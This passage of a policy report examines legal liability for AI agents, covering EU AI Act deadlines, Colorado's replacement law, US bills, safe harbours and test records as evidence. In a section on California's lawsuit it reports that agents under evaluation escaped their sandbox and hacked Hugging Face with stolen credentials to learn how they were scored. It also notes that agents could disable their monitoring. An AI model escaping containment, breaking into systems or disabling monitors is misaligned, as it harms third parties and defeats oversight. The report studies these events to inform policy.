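| Before use | Assesses the risks, tests the system and writes instructions | Appoints competent people to oversee it; public bodies and some others also assess its effect on people's rights |
| During use | Monitors the system, corrects faults and reports serious incidents | Follows the instructions, monitors the system, keeps logs and suspends use if it becomes dangerous |

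A deployer therefore has no general duty to test, even though it supplies the data and sets many of the permissions.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. It cites delays in technical standards and national preparations as reasons.

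The same regulation creates an incentive to launch early. A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to comply. A vendor that starts selling a CV-ranking agent to private companies in November 2027 can therefore skip the required test until it significantly changes the agent's design, while a vendor that starts in January 2028 has to test first.

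Most business agents fall outside these duties. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An agent that ranks job applicants is likely to be covered, but the refund agent isn't, and neither are most agents that write code, sort support tickets or manage a company's database, unless they serve one of the listed uses. Probably none of the six incidents described earlier involved a high-risk system.

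Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, including any purpose its advertising implies. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes them. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, but as drafted they could cover many general-purpose office agents. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that regulators would assess an agentic system as a whole, which should make it harder for a vendor to avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a hiring agent into harmless-looking parts.

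Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that a company can also become a provider without meaning to, by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk task. If someone in human resources uses a template to build an agent that ranks applicants, the employer may take on the duty to test it, perhaps without knowing that the agent exists.

### Colorado and Congress

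Colorado had planned the broadest American duty of this kind. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care and carry out annual impact assessments. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, and it starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

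ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. It keeps rules on disclosure and record-keeping, which the attorney general can enforce with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A company could probably comply without testing its agent. The loss to adversarial testing is limited, because a company could have written an impact assessment without attacking its agent.

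By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on advanced AI, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

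That liability could help the injured woman, because the model's developer is likely to have more money than the vendor. It would also give developers a reason to make their models resist hidden instructions. But the developer can't see which permissions the retailer gave its agent. If developers paid for everything, retailers would have less reason to limit those permissions or test the finished agent, so the final wording should leave deployers responsible for their own choices.

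### California's suit against OpenAI

The most prominent lawsuit over an AI agent's actions arose from a test rather than a business deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking ability when agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

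California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also alleges that OpenAI developed and tested its technology without the necessary "safeguards and monitoring" (AFP, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*), and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

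A group of state attorneys general had earlier demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the model, which could mislead readers into thinking customers were using it. The harm came from the test itself, so the suit can't show how a court would treat a company that launched an untested agent, although it is a good reason to isolate tests properly. The EU's AI Act might not have covered such an evaluation, because the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory exempts testing before a model or system reaches the market.

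Two features of the suit could still matter for agents in business. A state can sue over a public nuisance without waiting for individual victims to trace their losses, which avoids one of the problems Shavell describes. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. Damages make a company pay for harm, which may never happen or may fall on people who never sue. Taking the profits from an early launch would remove the reason for launching early. The court hasn't ruled on either point, and a retailer's profit from using an untested refund agent for four weeks would be much harder to calculate than OpenAI's profits.

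### Whether the law rewards testing before launch

| Rule | Effect on testing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Rewards a test at any time before the harm | In force, with little case law on agents |
| California's AB 316 | None directly; removes one defence | In force since January 2026 |
| EU product liability directive | Rewards fewer defects, however the company finds them | Covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
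| EU AI Act | Requires a test before launch for high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Colorado's replacement law | None directly | From January 2027, unless delayed |

Only the AI Act has a rule about the order of testing and deployment. The others make a company bear a larger share of the loss, which makes it more likely to test. But stronger liability alone usually won't make companies test before they deploy. Even a retailer that bears every loss does better by launching first, unless its agent could do exceptional harm, such as injuring many people.

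A safe harbour might do more. It protects a company from some or all liability if the company has taken a specified precaution. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain data breach claims if their security programme follows a recognised standard. Colorado's original AI Act included a defence for companies that found and fixed a violation through adversarial testing and followed a recognised risk framework, but that defence was removed along with the rest of the Act. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 includes a similar defence, but the law prohibits only a few uses of AI.

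The effect depends on when the company has to test. After a test that catches 60% of serious failures, the retailer still faces an expected loss of 5% × 40% × $10 million, or $200,000 a year. Suppose that a safe harbour removed all of its liability for those remaining failures:

| Expected yearly result for a retailer that otherwise bears all losses, compared with never testing | No safe harbour | Safe harbour after a test at any time | Safe harbour only after a test before launch |
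|---|---|---|---|
| Test first, then launch | $40,000 better | $240,000 better | $240,000 better |
| Launch, then test in the first four weeks | $217,000 better | $402,000 better | $217,000 better |

The retailer tests first only if the safe harbour requires it to and removes at least about 88% of the remaining liability. A retailer that expects to bear only 30% of losses would launch first anyway, because it is seldom sued and so gains little from protection against lawsuits.

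In this example, the people who get hurt would lose $200,000 a year in expected compensation so that the retailer would wait four weeks and avoid $23,000 of expected harm. A safe harbour makes more sense if companies wouldn't otherwise test at all, or if it gives only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care and the test fits into time the company would have spent waiting anyway.

A law that grants immunity to companies for meeting a standard needs one that is hard for an unsafe agent to pass. Europe's closest equivalent is a set of technical standards for the AI Act. Companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act. When Data Protection Report described the standards in May 2026, three were out for public comment, including one on cybersecurity, and most were still in preparation. AIUC-1, a private standard, is further along, but its author also arranges insurance, so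 a legislature should hesitate to base immunity on it.

### Test records as evidence

Another reason for companies to hesitate is that a test creates evidence. If the retailer's testers report that 3 of 300 hostile emails worked, and the retailer launches anyway, the injured woman's lawyers will show the jury that report, which would not exist if the retailer had never tested. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a client not to test, or to write down as little as possible.

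Companies have a realistic worry that studying their models and publishing the results will give plaintiffs more to quote against them. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report that internally deployed agents could disable monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

Having no records can also hurt a company's defense. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada offered no evidence of what the discounted fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted the customer's figure. A jury may well infer that a company didn't test because it didn't want to know. The EU's product liability directive helps less than it appears to, because a manufacturer has to disclose only the evidence it has, and one that never tested has no results to withhold. But once the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, the absence of a required test could itself lead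 a court to presume a defect.

Some companies ask lawyers to commission tests of their AI agents, hoping to keep the results confidential. A court may uphold that confidentiality, but the arrangement makes the results hard to show to the buyers and insurers who need them most.

A better compromise could borrow from American evidence law. If a shop repairs a broken step after someone falls, the victim generally can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, because courts don't want to discourage repairs. The rule doesn't cover tests done before the accident. A legislature could extend it to faults that a company found by testing and fixed before launch, while still letting victims use results that the company ignored.
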